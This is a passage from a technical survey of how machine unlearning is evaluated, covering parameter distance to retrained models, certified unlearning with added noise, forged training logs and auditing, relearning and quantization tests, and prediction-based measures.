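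On the classification tasks in *Lethe*, the medical imaging benchmark, the original models were on average only about 0.35 from the retrained ones before any unlearning. The gentler unlearning methods ended between 0.2 and 0.5. A distance of 0.4 is therefore worse than leaving the model alone, though it would look excellent by itself. Harsher methods moved the models much further away, and one reached a distance of 28 on a visual question-answering task.

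The remedy is to score the unchanged original model in the same way as every unlearned model. A convenient form is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|}{\|\theta^o-\theta^r\|}$$

which is 0 for a perfect match with the retrained weights, 1 for a method that does nothing, and above 1 for a method that moves the model further away. Izzo and colleagues report their L2 results this way. When they deleted 100 typical records from a synthetic dataset, the original model was only about 0.08 from the retrained one. The influence method's ratio was 0.14 and that of their own method was 0.88, so the methods ended about 0.01 and 0.07 away. Both distances look small, but one method closed most of the gap and the other closed very little of it.

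A ratio below 1 still doesn't prove forgetting, since the influence method reduced the distance on the Yelp data but left the artificial feature's weight in place. Model A in the hospital example has a ratio of 1.26 although its predictions are perfect, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove failure. The control can reveal when a small distance isn't due to the method, but it can't make the distance sensitive to the weights that matter. Researchers also need to measure the distance between two retrained models, because a ratio near 1 may only reflect variation between retraining runs, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

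These controls matter for output comparisons too. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made an image generator unlearn the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. They measured the gap between two models using the likelihood each assigned to images the other generated. For Monet, the gap was 0.27 between two retrained models, 84.4 between the original and retrained models, and about 172 to 335 between the retrained model and the models produced by four unlearning methods. The order was the same for the other two painters.

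The original model was therefore closer to the retrained models than any unlearned model was, although a classifier still recognised Monet's style in essentially all the images the original model made when asked for that style. The unlearned models were so far from the retrained ones partly because they behaved unnaturally. The two methods that the classifier scored best tended to produce images with no particular style, whereas retrained models consistently substituted a different style. Without the original model's score, readers might have thought the method that scored 172 was the most successful, even though it had moved the model further from the retrained ones.

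*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that unlearning in image classifiers brought their accuracy closer to the retrained model's, but the internal representations of every unlearned model were still more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

Researchers can also choose forget sets on which an unchanged model would clearly fail. Wichert and Sikdar recommend using records that strongly influence the trained model. They found that unlearned models differed substantially from retrained ones when the forget set contained such records, and also when it was larger. Goel and colleagues deliberately mislabel the records to be forgotten, so that the original model makes recognisable mistakes. Such forget sets make failures visible, but they are not typical of the records people ask developers to delete, so a method's results on them may not predict how well it handles ordinary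 requests.

A forget set that is "hard" in another sense can make the problem worse. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched CIFAR-10 for the images whose influence is most difficult to erase and retrained ResNet-18 without them. Whether the forget set was 1% or 20% of the data, the retrained models misclassified almost none of the forgotten images. If the original model also classifies nearly all of them correctly, its accuracy on these images would match that of the retrained models without any unlearning, and a tester would need other evidence to tell them apart.

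Evidence that a record was removed may be hard to find even after exact retraining. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets to test whether membership inference could detect the removal of a single record. The test missed many removals, even though retraining had excluded the records. For 7.8% of the records, it detected the removal only when it used more of the network's internal values. A tester should therefore check that the same test can tell the original model from the retrained one for that forget set before treating a match with the retrained model as a sign of success.

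## Whether unlearning can be defined by closeness of parameters

A measured distance between two models is weak evidence of forgetting, but a proven limit on that distance can be the first step towards a guarantee. In certified unlearning, researchers prove that an edited model lies within a known distance of the retrained one, then add enough random noise to hide the difference. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no property of the weights can define unlearning, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without the deleted record. Thudi was also the lead author of *Unrolling SGD*, which proposed verification error the same year.

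### A loss with one minimum

Certified unlearning works best when the training loss has exactly one minimum, so that each retain set has one correct list of retrained weights, $\theta^r$. A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, meets this condition. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has such a loss.

The curvature also makes it possible to bound a distance without knowing $\theta^r$. The gradient is zero at the minimum and grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. If $L$ is the loss on the retain set and $\mu$ is its smallest curvature, then

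$$\|\theta-\theta^r\|\le\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}{\mu}$$

A developer can calculate the gradient at the edited weights and so limit their distance from the retrained model without retraining.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, edit the weights with a Newton step, which is the influence approximation described earlier:

$$\bar\theta=\theta^o+H^{-1}g$$

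As before, $g$ is the gradient on the deleted record, here including its share of the penalty, and $H$ is the curvature of the retain set's loss. In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. In logistic regression the curvature changes slightly along the way, and a small gradient remains. Guo and colleagues prove that it is at most $1/(\lambda^2n)$ for $n$ retained records, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and no record's feature vector is longer than 1. The smallest curvature is $\lambda n$, so dividing by it gives

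$$\|\bar\theta-\theta^r\|\le\frac{1}{\lambda^3n^2}$$

With 10,000 retained records and $\lambda=0.01$, the edited model is within 0.01 of the retrained one. With 100,000 records it is within 0.0001.

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound for a wider class of strongly convex losses. The bound for deleting $m$ of the $n$ training records is proportional to $m^2/n^2$, so deleting ten times as many records makes it 100 times as loose.

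### Why the bound needs noise

Guo and colleagues state that closeness to the retrained weights is not enough for unlearning. In their example, as with the hospital's rare diagnosis, only one record uses a given feature. If an unlearning method shrinks that feature's weight to 0.001, the weight is very close to the retrained value of 0, but anyone who sees it can tell that the record was in the training data.

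Their definition therefore compares probabilities. In its general form, an unlearning method satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every permitted forget set $S$ and every set $W$ of possible weights,

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in W]&\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{R}(D\setminus S)\in W]+\delta\\
\Pr[\mathcal{R}(D\setminus S)\in W]&\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in W]+\delta
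\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a reference procedure that never sees the forget set. With $\varepsilon=1$, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from rare exceptions that $\delta$ limits. An attacker who starts out thinking the two equally likely can therefore rarely become more than 73% sure which one produced the weights.

Guo and colleagues define $\mathcal{R}$ as ordinary retraining, so training itself has to be random. Sekhari and colleagues instead retrain and then run the unlearning method with nothing to delete, which adds the same noise to the reference. The original model can then stay free of noise until someone asks for a deletion.

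To get from a distance to this guarantee, suppose a developer has proved that $\|\bar\theta-\theta^r\|\le B$. Sekhari and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to each weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

For $B=0.01$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, this gives $\sigma\approx0.048$. If the two models really are 0.01 apart, the logarithm of how much likelier the published weights are under unlearning than under the reference is

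$$\frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma}\,z\approx0.021+0.206\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. The average, 0.021, is the KL divergence between the two noisy distributions, which is again the squared L2 distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. The logarithm exceeds $\varepsilon=1$ only when $z$ is above about 4.7, which happens roughly once in a million draws and so stays within $\delta$. Even an attacker who knew $\bar\theta$ and $\theta^r$ exactly would guess correctly only 54% of the time.

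Guo and colleagues add their noise during training, as a random linear term $b\cdot\theta$ in the loss. If the Newton step leaves a gradient $u$, the edited weights exactly minimize the loss with a slightly different random term, $(b-u)\cdot\theta$. If $b-u$ was nearly as likely to be drawn as $b$, an observer can't tell the edited model from one retrained exactly with another random draw.

They tested this on photographs of scenes, using a linear classifier on top of a network that other researchers had trained on public images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and in return the model could support more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for retraining. The number of deletions is limited because the leftover gradients add up until they are too large for the noise to hide.

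### The cost of noise in a neural network

The same calculation gives a much worse result for a large network. The length of a noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. In a linear model with 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, noise of 0.048 per weight has a length of about 1.4. In a network with 11 million weights it is

$$0.048\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx160$$

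The weight vectors of Wei and colleagues' ResNet-18 models had an L2 norm of only about 100, so the noise would overwhelm what the network had learned. The noise is about 16,000 times as long as the distance it hides, however small that distance is. Only the part of the noise along the line between the two models hides anything. The rest just damages the network, but the developer can't restrict the noise to that line without knowing where the retrained model is.

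The example also shows that the distance between one pair of models has little to do with the guarantee. Without noise, the two networks would be 0.01 apart and have no certificate. Adding independent noise would make them satisfy the definition, even though it would move them about 227 apart.

A more basic problem is that a deep network's loss is nonconvex and has many minima, so a small gradient at the edited weights doesn't show that they are near any particular retrained model. Guo and colleagues left nonconvex losses as an open problem. Where private data had also shaped the earlier layers, they trained those layers with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence, and used certified removal only on the final layer. On photographs of house numbers, at a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole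 network with differential privacy.

Later researchers extended certificates to whole networks by making assumptions about the loss. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 method that adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, so that a Newton step works even where the loss curves downwards. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues object that this method requires the developer to know the smallest curvature at the best model. They point out that other certificates require a single minimum, or a known limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

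Koloskova and colleagues avoid these assumptions. Their method shrinks the original model's weight vector to a length of at most $C_0$ if it is longer, then trains on the retain set with noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\right)+\xi_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained records, $\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}$ shortens it to length $C_1$ if it is longer, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The guarantee comes from comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a retrained model. After the initial shrinking, the two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Clipping ensures that the gradients push the runs apart by at most $2\eta C_1$ per step, and the noise gradually hides where each run started. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss because clipping enforces the limits directly.

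The guarantee doesn't ensure that the resulting model is useful. Since the reference goes through the same noisy procedure, a method that set every weight to zero would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. Koloskova and colleagues report that their method performs better than existing baselines. But Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to a small Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 training steps without noise didn't restore it.

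Dolgova and Stich attribute part of the problem to the certificate's breadth. It covers any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose a few steps of noisy training from the original model fail to produce an accurate model only 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$, the same steps from random weights would fail at most about 2.7% of the time, so they would retrain the model from scratch just as quickly. A method with this certificate therefore can't both produce an accurate model and take far less computation than retraining. The argument doesn't rule out narrower certificates that cover only some starting points.

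Their own method is narrower in this sense. It sets the noise according to a distance that the original and retrained models are unlikely to exceed when their random choices match. Only the proof uses this matching, and the guarantee still applies to the whole distribution of models. The method also adds noise to one block of weights at a time. With 100 equal blocks, the noise vector in each step is a tenth as long, although the noise per weight is the same. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

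Parameter distance is therefore a legitimate input to the certificate. But Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance instead of proving an upper limit on it, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is high enough. Matching is also essential. The independently retrained networks of Wei and colleagues were about 142 apart, and hiding that distance would take noise of about 690 per weight under the simple formula above.

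### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues begin with the fact that SGD updates the weights using only the average gradient of each batch of records. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient and so change the weights in nearly the same way. Suppose a model stores a single number, and training pulls it towards the mean of each batch. A batch containing 1 and 5 has exactly the same effect as one containing 2 and 4.

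Suppose the training data is 1, 2, 4 and 5, the model has settled at the mean, 3, and the owner of the 5 asks for it to be deleted. The developer could leave the model unchanged and present a training history in which every batch contained 2 and 4. The history is arithmetically correct, it never uses the 5, and it ends at 3. No one can tell from the weight alone whether the 5 was used.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined if success means reaching weights that training could have produced without the record. By that standard, the unchanged original model may already count as unlearned. They add that a log of the weights and batches at every step doesn't prove unlearning either, because a developer who has the true log may be able to replace the batches that contained the record. In their view, a developer can meaningfully claim to have unlearned only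 by showing, in a way outsiders can audit, that they ran a particular algorithm.

They support this with a theorem about two datasets drawn independently from the same source. As a batch gets larger, its average gradient tends to get closer to the average over the whole source, so large batches from either dataset produce similar steps. If the number and length of the possible training logs are fixed, the probability that each dataset can reproduce all of the other's logs, to within any chosen error per step, approaches 1 as the batches grow. In a small demonstration on MNIST, they also found substitute batches that closely reproduced individual training steps.

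The theorem guarantees little for batches of ordinary size. Its guaranteed probability is a product over all the steps of all the possible logs, so it shrinks very quickly. Even a 99% chance of matching each step would guarantee only a 0.004% chance of matching a single log of 1,000 steps. The guarantee is strongest when batches are so large that individual records hardly affect the average. Substitution is then easy partly because the model has learned little from any one record, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues suggest that such training may leak less about its data.

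### Possible histories and likely ones

A possible training run without the deleted record may be very different from ordinary retraining. In the example, the retained data is 1, 2 and 4, and ordinary retraining would settle near their mean, 2.33. A developer can get the original model's value, 3, from these records only by never using the 1.

Sekhari and colleagues note that the paper introducing SISA, the sharding scheme, defined unlearning to require only that the output could have arisen without the deleted data. This definition is too weak for noisy training, because Gaussian noise gives every set of weights some chance of appearing, so every model would count as unlearned.

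$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning avoids this by comparing how likely each outcome is. Suppose both the developer and the reference procedure add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A published value of 3 would be over four billion times as likely to come from the unchanged model as from a model retrained on 1, 2 and 4. The unchanged model therefore fails the test, even though a false history could produce the same weight.

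Thudi, Jia and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that a developer could also choose how often to draw each substitute batch, so that the whole distribution of training logs matched the original. But training with specially chosen batches is a different algorithm from ordinary retraining. The certified definition fixes the reference procedure in advance, so a developer can't change it afterwards to suit the model they already have.

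The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Thudi, Jia and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but say someone must still check that the developer ran the certified algorithm. No one can tell from the weights whether the developer did. For example, a developer could draw the noise many times and publish the result closest to the original model. Each draw would look legitimate, but the certificate would no longer apply, because it holds only if the developer publishes the result of the first draw.

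### How feasible it is to fake a training history

Later researchers tested how well substitute batches pass an audit. An auditor can repeat each logged step and measure the error as the L2 distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones. Even an honest log produces some error because of the rounding differences described earlier, so the audit can detect a substitute batch only if it produces a larger error.

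*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives efficiently checkable conditions under which no other data could have produced a given training step exactly. These conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments, which rules out exact substitution at those steps. But an auditor who tolerates rounding errors must also consider whether other data could have produced nearly the same step.

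*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) measured the errors from honest recomputation and from substituting other records on small image classifiers. Honest recomputation on the same type of processor usually differed from the log by about $10^{-8}$, and the largest error between different processors was about $10^{-6}$. Existing substitution methods usually produced errors between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, which an auditor could easily detect. Some substitutes were as accurate as honest recomputation only late in training on MNIST, when one record in a batch of 1,000 needed replacing, and even then not reliably. The deleted record would also have appeared in earlier batches, where the substitutes were far less accurate.

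An auditor still has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, an honest developer who trained on a different processor may fail, while a looser one makes it easier for a dishonest developer to pass. When Suliman and colleagues turned off certain speed optimisations, recomputing on the same hardware produced no error, but recomputing on different hardware still did. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes that the developer give the auditor extra information to remove the effect of the hardware.

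Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all the records that could replace a deleted one while changing the gradient by no more than a small tolerance. Under certain assumptions about the model, these records fill a tiny fraction of the space of possible data, and the fraction shrinks rapidly as the tolerance does. Records drawn at random will therefore almost never qualify. Dixit and colleagues argue that a dishonest developer would need unusual records, which statistical tests could flag.

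However, a dishonest developer would search for a substitute instead of drawing one at random, and even a tiny set of solutions may contain one. Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many batches with exactly the same gradient may exist if records can take any numerical values. Finding one made of valid images and labels seems much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

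These results weaken the claim that a training log is worthless as evidence. They give less support to comparisons of final weights, because the auditor also needs the intermediate weights and the batches. A genuine log helps only a developer who retrained without the deleted record. In approximate unlearning, the genuine log contains that record, so the developer has to show that a later step removed its influence.

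### Auditing the algorithm

With a strongly convex loss, an auditor doesn't need to know how training reached the weights. In the example with retained data 1, 2 and 4, the gradient of the average squared error at a weight of 3 is $2(3-2.33)\approx1.33$. It would be zero at the retrained weight, so the developer can't satisfy the auditor by claiming to have trained on batches of 2 and 4. The auditor can use the gradient on the retain set to bound the weight's distance from the only minimum. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) applies this to a method that takes a few gradient steps on the retain set and then adds noise. To certify the result, an auditor only has to check that the gradient was small before the noise and that the developer added the noise. The gradient check takes a single pass through the retained records.

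In a deep network, the gradient can be small at many different sets of weights, so an auditor can't verify unlearning from the gradient alone and has to check the computation itself. Thudi, Jia and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer proves that a program ran as claimed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim about a computation is true without revealing the private data behind it.

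Such a proof can show which records a computation used, but Thudi, Jia and colleagues warn that a developer could first choose substitute records and then run a verifiable computation on them. They therefore want restrictions on where training data may come from, but leave open what those should be.

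## Distance from the original model as a sign of lasting forgetting

L2 distance has another use, which needs no retrained model. A developer can measure how far unlearning moved the weights from where they started:

$$\|\theta^u-\theta^o\|$$

Researchers who use distance from the original model to judge whether forgetting will last treat a larger distance as better. If the weights have barely changed, the knowledge may only be suppressed, and a little more training could bring it back. A relearning test can check whether the distance correctly predicts lasting forgetting.

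### Relearning tests

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model to measure how quickly the forgotten material returns. The simplest version counts the passes through the forget set that the model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that this count can be misleading, because one pass with large steps may have the same effect as many passes with small ones.

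Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error over the first $K$ steps instead:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi^*\right]$$

Here $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. Under this measure, a larger total counts as better. But a model retrained without the forget set can also learn it quickly if the retain set contains similar patterns. An unlearned model that learns the forget set more slowly than the retrained model is probably damaged. A method can also raise the total just by increasing the model's error before relearning begins.

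Relearning tests can reveal differences between models that their outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs in both languages until the two nearly agreed. When they trained on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English model did. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The difference therefore came from the starting weights.

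The result of a relearning test depends on how the tester trains the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured "extraction strength", which is 1 minus the share of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. One unlearned model scored 0.035. One pass of training on the forget set or the retain set alone left the score at about 0.04, but one pass on both raised it to 0.461. After ten passes on both, the unlearned model reached 0.999, and even a retrained model reached 0.365. A tester should therefore try several kinds of training and compare each result with a retrained model's.

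### Images that return without being shown again

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could regain accuracy on forgotten images without seeing them again. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes as the forget set, because a model retrained without typical ones would still recognise them. After unlearning, they trained each model for ten more passes on the retain set, sometimes adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten images.

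Several unlearning methods had cut accuracy on the forget set to around 50%, close to the retrained model's. Ten passes of training on only the retained images brought it back to nearly 100%, while the same training left the retrained model at about 50%. The unlearned models can't have learned to recognise the aeroplanes in the forget set from the retained images, or the retrained model would have too, so the information must have remained in their weights. A simple membership inference test did not detect this. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, and 52.2% for the retrained model.

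Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights. The methods whose models regained the images most easily had generally moved the weights least. Two methods that trained on the retain set with a penalty on large weights were among those that had moved the weights further and whose models regained the images less easily.

They also tested linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between two sets of weights:

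$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta^o+t\,\theta^u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The original and retrained models weren't connected, although they had started from the same random weights. SCRUB's model was still connected to the original, so further training could lead back without crossing a region of high loss. L2 distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than linear connectivity did. One method deliberately created a high-loss barrier while moving the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them a long way.

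These results led to two new methods that increase the distance directly. Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model an L2 distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original model.

Weight Distortion's model, given a single pass of repair before the relearning test, regained only 61% accuracy on the forgotten images. A model trained for one pass with the penalty on large weights, but without noise, regained 99.99%. The noise also reduced accuracy on test images, which was 90% for the first model and 94% for the second. Training for 100 passes with the penalty alone prevented relearning nearly as well as noise did and kept test accuracy at 93%, but required a third as many passes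 as the original training.

Neither new method needs the forget set. Each is a partial form of retraining that disrupts what the model has learned and rebuilds it from retained data. Lee and colleagues varied the amount of damage directly by mixing an unlearned model's weights with random noise, then training the result to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. This suggests that overwriting the old weights causes the resistance, and that distance from the original model predicts resistance when it reflects how much a method has overwritten.

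### Large distances with nothing forgotten

Weights can also move a long way without the model losing any information. If a developer only reorders the original model's hidden units, the weights may end up far from where they started, but the reordered model would relearn at the same speed as the original because further training changes both in the same way. There will often be a loss barrier on the straight line between the two models, so a linear mode connectivity test would also wrongly suggest lasting forgetting. Unlearning methods don't normally reorder units, which helps explain why distance was informative in the image experiments.

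Random noise can also move a model far from the original without making it forget much. Chen and colleagues added noise to a 14-billion-parameter language model, which moved it a distance of 404 but lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cyber security questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Their own unlearning method moved the model a similar distance, 443, and cut accuracy to 42.9%. In a relearning test on retained data, the noisy model's accuracy fell by another 2.7 points. A tester who looked only at the distance and the change during relearning would have rated the noisy model highly, although it had almost nothing to relearn.

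A model can also resist relearning without being far from the original. The table gives results for a Llama model with about a billion parameters on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The forget set was 10% of the data, and the relearning test trained each model for one pass through the forget and retain sets together. GradDiff, NPO and RMU use gradient-based training to suppress the forgotten material, while SP and FRP set selected weights to zero.

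| Model | Distance from the original | Extraction strength before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.77 | 0.082 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.07 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 1.26 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| Retrained | 3.26 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| SP | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.275 |

The retrained model regained the least, although it was only 3.26 from the original. "Retraining" here means repeating the fine-tuning on TOFU without the forget set, so the retrained and original models share nearly everything they learned in pretraining. SP's model was furthest from the original but regained more than FRP's.

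### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose a score called the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG), which measures where an update falls. Take the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to unit $i$ in the original model. Let $a^f_j$ and $a^r_j$ be the typical size of that input on samples of the forget set and the retain set. Then

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{a^f_j}{a^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{a^r_j}{a^f_j+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

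where $D_{ij}$ is the squared change in the weight, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity over all the weights that the score covers. FRAG is high when unlearning mainly changed large weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set. Doubling the whole update doesn't change it.

Whether forgetting lasts depends partly on which weights changed, because training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input. If an input is always zero on the retain set, training on that set can't change the weights attached to it. For example, suppose a hospital predicts the cost of a stay as $w_1+w_2x$, where $x$ is 1 for a deleted patient with a rare diagnosis and 0 for everyone else. The original weights are $(10,5)$, which predict 15 for this patient and 10 for the others. Changing them to $(10,0)$ or to $(5,5)$ lowers the patient's prediction to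 10, and both changes have an L2 distance of 5. Further training on the other patients doesn't change $(10,0)$. But it turns $(5,5)$ back into $(10,5)$, because $(5,5)$ predicts only 5 for them and training corrects the error through $w_1$.

This protection weakens if the relearning data includes forgotten records, because they activate the inputs again. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and tested FRAG with the forget and retain sets together. They compared 30 models from five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama, leaving out models that unlearning had ruined. The rank correlation with the increase in extraction strength was −0.36 for L2 distance and −0.78 for FRAG, where −1 would mean a higher score always went with less recovery. Including FRP, a pruning method they built on the same principle as FRAG, could have inflated the result. Without its six models, the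 correlations were −0.10 for L2 distance and −0.74 for FRAG.

However, the paper's results for individual models support FRAG less strongly. Recalculating from them reproduces both figures for L2 distance but gives only about −0.60 and −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference. FRAG still does better than L2 distance, but by a smaller margin.

Much of both correlations comes from the contrast between pruning and gradient training. The pruned models were all more than 100 away from the original, while the others were all less than 4 away. Among the 18 models that weren't pruned, the listed results give a correlation of +0.38 for L2 distance, which has the wrong sign, and about +0.1 for FRAG. Eighteen related models are too few to establish that moving further increases relearning, but they don't support the claim that it reduces it. Chen and colleagues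 concede that FRAG separates selective updates from diffuse ones much better than it ranks diffuse ones.

The comparison between the two pruning methods is more direct evidence that location matters. SP's model, at a distance of 120.1, regained 0.144 in extraction strength, while FRP's, at 122.8, regained 0.049. But FRP's model also scored lower on general usefulness, at 0.366 compared with 0.499, so damage to the model may explain some of its resistance. FRAG is also sensitive to the definition of an important weight. Switching to a definition based on squared gradients changed the correlation on the smaller Llama from −0.92 to +0.57.

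Linear mode connectivity predicted even less in these language models. Of the 46 unlearned models, 42 had no barrier between them and the original, yet those 42 differed greatly in how much forgotten knowledge they regained. Cheng and Amiri found that forgetting doesn't build up evenly along the straight line from the original to the unlearned model. Models along that line may behave much like the original for most of the way and then change abruptly.

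### When rounding undoes forgetting

Developers often round a language model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning without further training. They used news articles and the Harry Potter books to test unlearning methods that try to keep the model useful. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

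With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so the rounding step is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 with 4 bits, and the change disappears. With 8 bits they round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, so most of the change remains. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning methods usually make very small updates to protect the model's other abilities, so many weights round to the same values as in the original model.

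Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical changes per weight were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between values in a common 4-bit format. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, that gap was about 0.00084. An L2 distance of 0.75 in that model could mean that every weight moved by a hundredth of the gap, or that one weight in 10,000 moved by the whole gap and the rest stayed still. Rounding to 4 bits would erase most of the changes only in the first case.

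Some changes would survive rounding, because some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change moves them across it. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of a hundredth of a rounding step gives about 1% of them a new rounded value. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) therefore measures the fraction of edited weights whose rounded value changes, which is more informative here than the total distance.

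Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a complementary explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that forgetting held only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, whereas performance on retained data held up under larger changes. Rounding can push a model out of that region without returning every weight to its original value.

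Larger updates can help, but they may also harm the model. Zhang and colleagues made forgetting survive rounding better by using larger steps on selected parts of the network, but in one case the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to 0. Rounding and relearning are also separate problems. In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, further training restored the forgotten images, but rounding didn't.

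### Why this does not rescue the comparison with retraining

Distance from the original model is most useful as a warning. If a method has barely changed a large language model, its developer should check whether relearning or rounding the weights brings the data back. A large distance is encouraging when the method has overwritten old weights and rebuilt the model from retained data, but the developer still has to test whether the model forgot the data in the first place.

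This does not make a small distance from a retrained model better evidence of forgetting, and that measure can conflict with distance from the original model. In the TOFU results, the retrained model was 3.26 from the original. By the triangle inequality, RMU's model was at most 4.52 from the retrained one, and FRP's was at least 108 from it. RMU would rank far ahead of FRP on verification error, which measures distance from the retrained model, even though RMU's extraction strength rose to 0.701 after relearning and FRP's rose only to 0.121.

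## Judging unlearning by outputs and internal representations instead

Instead of comparing weights, researchers can compare two models' predictions or hidden-layer activations on the same record. A replacement for parameter distance should avoid four of its faults. The result shouldn't change when hidden units are reordered or rescaled. Variation between retraining runs shouldn't be counted as remembered data. A model shouldn't be penalized for keeping information that can also be learned from the retain set. A few poorly forgotten records shouldn't be hidden by an average over many.

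### Divergence between predictions

The simplest output-space measure is the KL divergence between the unlearned model's predictions and the retrained model's, averaged over the forget set. Reordering or rescaling hidden units doesn't affect this measure.

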